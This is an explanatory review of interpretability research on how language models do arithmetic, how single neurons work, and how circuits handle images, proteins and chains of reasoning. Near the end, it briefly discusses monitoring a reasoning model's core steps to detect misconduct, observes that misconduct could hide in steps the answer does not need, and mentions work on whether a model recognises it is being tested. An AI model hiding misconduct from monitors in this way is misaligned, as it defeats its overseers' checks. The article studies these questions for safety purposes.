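Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like a clock hand, and the linear term a stretches the circles into a helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees stands for 5, the last digit of 95. The circle with T = 100 gives the last two digits in the same way.

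They tested the helix by patching activations in GPT-J. Restoring the real activation for one number raised the logit of the correct sum by 8.34 at the best layer. Restoring only its helix approximation raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial approximation with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

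This is good evidence about how the models represent numbers, but weaker evidence for the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that turns two helices into a third. They expected that step to use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and acknowledged that the clock might be one of several methods. When they replaced the activity of the important neurons in GPT-J with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The helix also did worse than a generic approximation on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

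The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a result leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 follows one of the rules in the bag, and its response is also a wave with a period of 5. The accounts still differ on how organised the computation is. Nikankin and colleagues described an "unordered combination" of rules, whereas the clock has separate stages for building the sum and reading it out. The indirect heuristics they found, which prepare information for later layers, also suggest some order. On the other hand, neurons that respond to a single range of results are hard to explain with a few repeating waves.

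Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku found both rough and exact paths for addition. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a kind of lookup table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers noted that several of these steps were heuristics like those Nikankin's team had described, and that almost nothing in the model represented the full answer until the last layers. They regarded the helix work as complementary, but found some important features that waves don't describe, such as one for sums starting with 95.

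The lookup step was also active in text with no written sum. It helped the model predict the year in a journal citation from the volume number, and swapping it for a different lookup step changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A memorised rule can therefore apply quite broadly. Anthropic's method uses a simplified copy of the model, so it can miss or distort steps, but the agreement is still notable because the researchers hadn't sorted neurons into rule types chosen in advance.

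### Whether a neuron is a sound unit

The bag of heuristics explanation depends on single neurons having understandable functions. Many researchers had given up on that idea because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's activations into more readable features. Several studies in 2026 supported Nikankin's choice to study neurons, which had looked old-fashioned by comparison.

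In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis and warned that the estimate depends on how one handles weak activations and what counts as one job. The estimate is close to the 91% in the arithmetic paper, but the two measure different things, since a neuron that follows a single rule in arithmetic may do something unrelated in ordinary text.

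In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. Nikankin and colleagues had already combined inputs and outputs in this way when they classified direct heuristics.

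Even when neurons can be understood one at a time, a model may need many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9% or less. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These figures are for predicting text in general, so they don't contradict the 1.5% that sufficed for a single arithmetic operation. But they suggest that explaining a large model's wider behaviour neuron by neuron would take far more labelling than people could do by hand.

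Automation may help with that, and with the bias that comes from people choosing the rule types. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons and tested how well the descriptions predicted when the neurons would be active. A similar test on the arithmetic neurons could show whether the 9% that fit none of the five types follow rules of their own.

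## 2025 to 2026: images, proteins and chains of reasoning

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin and colleagues used circuits to find a fault and partly fix it, whereas the arithmetic study had explained a behaviour without trying to improve it. Vision-language models usually answer a question about an image less accurately than the same question about a text, and the team wanted to know where in the model the two cases diverge.

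### One question, two formats

The team built five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In the counting task, the model receives either a picture of seven objects or a list of their names, and has to count the trees. The arithmetic task presents a sum either as text or as an image on a white background. The other three tasks are naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The team removed photographs that revealed the answer, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

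The table gives each model's lead on text over images, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Task | Qwen2-7B-VL | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
| Arithmetic | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Colour by position | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

Text won in 13 of the 15 cases. Pixtral did better on images in the other two.

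For each case, the team looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. The text circuits contained 7% of the model's components on average and the image circuits 15%, partly because an image takes up more tokens. To compare two circuits, the team divided the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 components each that share 40 have 160 distinct components in total, so their overlap is 25%. The team then rescaled the overlap so that the amount expected by chance counts as zero, and the average came to only 18%.

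The overlap was close to zero where the model processes the image or text itself, which the paper calls the data. It was 12% at the question and 38% at the final position, where the model produces its answer.

Different components can still perform the same function, so the team also tested swapping them. They replaced the text circuit's components at the question with those from the image circuit and measured faithfulness on text prompts again. They repeated this in the other direction and for the other two parts of the prompt. Swapping the components at the question or the final position reduced faithfulness only slightly, while swapping those that process the data reduced it to the level of randomly chosen components.

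The data swap was a harsher test than the other two. A list of words and a grid of image patches can't be matched position by position, so the team let the swapped components act at every data position. They concluded that data processing is the main cause of the accuracy gap. But the test shows only that the components aren't interchangeable, which could also be true of a model that handled both formats perfectly. They then tested the cause more directly.

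### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues compared the activations of image tokens with those of the matching text, layer by layer, and found that the two became more alike in later layers. But by then the model had already moved information from the image tokens to the question and the final position. The team guessed that the model would do better if the later, more word-like activations were available earlier.

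They tested this with back-patching, a technique from earlier work on language models. It needs no training and has three steps:

1. Run the model on an image and a question, and store the image tokens' activations at a late layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, but overwrite the image tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the stored ones.
3. Let the second run continue to the answer.

The image tokens therefore pass through the layers in between twice. For Qwen2 on the sentiment task, the team got the best result by copying the tokens' representations from five layers centred on layer 15 to five centred on layer 5.

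Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which the team reported as about 32% of the gap. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, but no model gained more than 2.4 on factual recall. Without Pixtral's sentiment gain, the average would be about 3.7 points.

The team's method of choosing layers probably inflates these figures. They tried source layers from the second half of the model, destination layers from the first half and three window sizes, then reported the best result. For a model with 40 layers, that is about 1,200 settings. The search may have been wider, because one winning setting for Qwen2 copies from layer 11 and another copies to layer 15, which can't both fit the stated ranges. The appendix reserves a quarter of the prompts for evaluating circuits but mentions no separate prompts for choosing layers, so the team apparently chose and scored the settings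 on the same prompts. With 245 images for sentiment and fewer than 400 for counting, the best of so many settings will show some gain by luck. Luck alone may explain a gain of a point or two, but it is very unlikely to explain the gain of 17.8 points.

A test on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, is more convincing. The three models gained 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 points on 3,000 questions. The team seems to have tuned its settings on the test questions here too, but luck matters less in a sample of that size.

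Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help by itself. As a control, the team back-patched the text prompts, whose activations already resemble text. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of the comparisons. This supports the team's explanation, although Qwen2 and Gemma already got 99% of the typed sums right and had almost no room to improve. Repeating the back-patching lowered accuracy in all but one case, so more computation doesn't reliably help.

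### Choosing better circuits

The image study used one method of selecting circuits, and other methods can select different ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark Nikankin contributed to, compares these methods on four tasks and five models. It has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model represents a particular concept.

Nikankin's group then entered the MIB shared task. Their entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), concerned edges, the connections between a model's components. Existing methods give an edge a positive score if the edge helps the model reach the right answer and a negative score if it hurts. A simple algorithm then works backwards from the output and adds the highest-ranked edges.

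The team kept the scoring method but changed how they selected edges in three ways. They recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. For GPT-2 on one task, 9.1% of edges switched sign between samples. They also reserved a share of the circuit for helpful edges. Finally, they replaced the step-by-step algorithm with integer programming, which looks for the set of edges with the highest total score within a size limit.

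On the public test sets, their chosen combinations beat the old algorithm in four of six cases on each of the benchmark's two measures, mostly by small margins. A more useful finding came from early experiments, where integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues inferred that the scores don't match the edges' real importance very well.

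In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the organisers, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), praised the entry for circuits that behave much like the full model. A rival entry that combined several scoring methods did best on the other measure, which rewards finding components that help performance. Only three teams entered this track, and two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov, were also on Nikankin's team.

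### Repeats in proteins

*Induction Meets Biology*, which appeared at ICML 2026, applied circuit analysis to protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins contain the same stretch more than once, often with mutations. The team hid one amino acid in one of two copies and had two models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill it in. Both were right at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79% of the time when up to half of the amino acids differed.

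The circuit for mutated repeats also worked on identical ones, but the reverse was not true. Its first layers combine attention heads that attend to positions a fixed distance away in the chain with neurons that respond to chemically similar amino acids. In the middle layers, a few induction heads find the matching position in the other copy of the repeat and carry over its amino acid. Language models also use induction heads to continue a repeated phrase. MLPs in the last layers then adjust the prediction.

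Many important neurons responded to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. Older programs that biologists use to find repeats score similarity in much the same way. As in the arithmetic study, people had defined the categories in advance, and the analysis covered only examples that the models got right. It also covered only proteins with exactly two copies of a repeat. The models did badly when mutations had inserted or deleted amino acids.

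### Which reasoning steps matter

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important*, Nikankin and colleagues studied which steps of that working the answer depends on, and whether those steps can be identified from the model's activations. They used five open models and two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. A step is roughly a sentence, and the reasoning averaged between 68 and 191 steps, depending on the model and dataset.

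The team called a step important if removing it kept the model from reaching the right answer. Removing a single step rarely changed anything, because the chains were so repetitive. They therefore looked for a small set of steps, which they called the core, from which they could remove no more steps. The core had to pass two tests.

The first test is sufficiency. The model receives the problem, the chosen steps and a phrase such as "So the answer is", and produces five completions. At least four must be correct. But a single sentence stating the answer would pass this test, so the second test, attainability, checks whether the model would plausibly have written the chosen steps. It uses perplexity, which is higher for text that the model finds less probable:

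attainability = 1 − (P(steps) − P(full chain)) / (P(answer alone) − P(full chain))

where P is the perplexity given the problem. Suppose the full chain has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer 12 and the chosen steps 3.5. Attainability is then 1 − 1.5/10, or 0.85, which passes the threshold of 0.8.

The team kept only problems that a model solved with its reasoning and usually failed without it. They deleted steps that gave the answer away, and cut each chain at the earliest point where the steps so far passed both tests. For the smallest DeepSeek model on HARP, these filters left 726 of 4,886 problems.

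There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the team removed steps one at a time, starting with the least important, and kept each removal if the remaining steps still passed. They compared three ways of ranking the steps. One used gradients inside the model to measure how strongly each step influenced later ones. Another used the judgement of an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text. Both of these first discarded all the steps that seemed to have no influence on the answer. The third order was random. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the shortened chain, so lower is better:

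| Problems | Ranking | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP | Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| HARP | Gradients | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| MATH-500 | Random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| MATH-500 | Gradients | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |

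Nikankin and colleagues wrote that the gradient ranking "consistently yields the smallest core subsequences", and it did in nine of ten cases. The exception was Olmo3 on HARP, where random order gave 24.1% and the gradient ranking 26.3%. An appendix table lists 20.1% for what appears to be the same quantity as the 26.3%, with no explanation of the difference. In the other nine cases, the gradient ranking's advantage was only 1.7 to 4 points, so most of the shortening came from the removal tests rather than the ranking.

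Gemini's ranking was worse than random order in all ten cases, by 5 to 12 points, which makes it a poor measure of how much the text reveals. It's unclear why the ranking did so badly, but one possibility is that discarding many steps at once makes some of the remaining ones indispensable.

### Reading importance from activations

The team then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. They labelled the steps in the core as important and those discarded in the first stage as removable. They left out the steps in between, which makes the task easier. A probe using all of a model's layers scored 80% to 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. A step's activations can't contain anything from later steps, so the probe's success means they already hold clues to whether the rest of the chain will need that step.

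The scores are probably a little high. The team reported each probe's best result on the evaluation data over 30 rounds of training. They also describe splitting the data by step rather than by problem, so steps from the same chain could have appeared in both training and evaluation.

Gemini scored at most 60% on the same question, even when given the whole chain. It had only a written definition of importance, while the probes learned from thousands of labelled steps. Classifiers trained on the text are a fairer comparison, and they also did worse than the probes. The same type of probe did much worse, scoring 57% to 73% on HARP, when the model processed each step without the problem or the earlier steps.

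Since gradients had produced the labels, the probes might only have learned to predict gradients. To test this, the team trained new probes on labels from the random-order search. These scored 75% to 83%, about as well as before, while probes trained on meaningless labels scored 50%. This makes it unlikely that the original probes were only predicting gradients.

The results on transfer between models are mixed. When the team fed one model's chain to another and trained a probe on the second model's activations, the probe predicted the first model's labels just as well. When they applied an already trained probe to a different model's activations, converted by a linear map, accuracy fell to 65–70% within the DeepSeek family and 50–67% across families. The models may represent importance differently, or the conversion may lose information the probe uses.

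The successful transfer also complicates the paper's main claim, that activations contain more information about importance than the text does. The second model had only the first model's text to work from, so the information must be in the text, and the activations make it easier to extract. The team did not test whether a model uses this information when it reasons, so "know" in the title is too strong a word for what a probe can establish.

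The team also tried to translate the probes' weights into words but got nonsense, and it couldn't sort the core steps into types by their function. No probe that used a single layer was as accurate as one that used all of them.

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that monitoring the core may be more informative than monitoring the full chain, since many steps that look significant can be removed. That is plausible for checking how a model reached an answer, but less clear for detecting misconduct, which could easily appear in a step the answer doesn't need. The search finds only one core, and removing steps in a different order might leave another. All the experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, and finding the core requires knowing the answer.

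### Scaling up

In a talk at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, Nikankin presented the arithmetic and image studies, the same two that Belinkov used as examples. According to the abstract, MIT CSAIL's *Model circuits interpretability, and the road to scale it up*, he was also working to extend the method to prompts that follow no template and to long outputs, with the goal of "decomposing real-world model behaviors".

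His published work is still some way from that. In the image study, all the prompts for a task had to have the same kind of token in each position, and every answer had to be a single word. The reasoning study dealt with long outputs, but it used whole sentences and probes and didn't identify a circuit.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had meanwhile given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to work that it can test on today's models. He argued that researchers should judge their methods on objective tasks tied to concrete safety goals. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simply steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

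Nikankin's plan to break real behaviour down into circuits is closer to the older ambition. Back-patching fits the newer one better, because the team improved the models without fully explaining how they process images.
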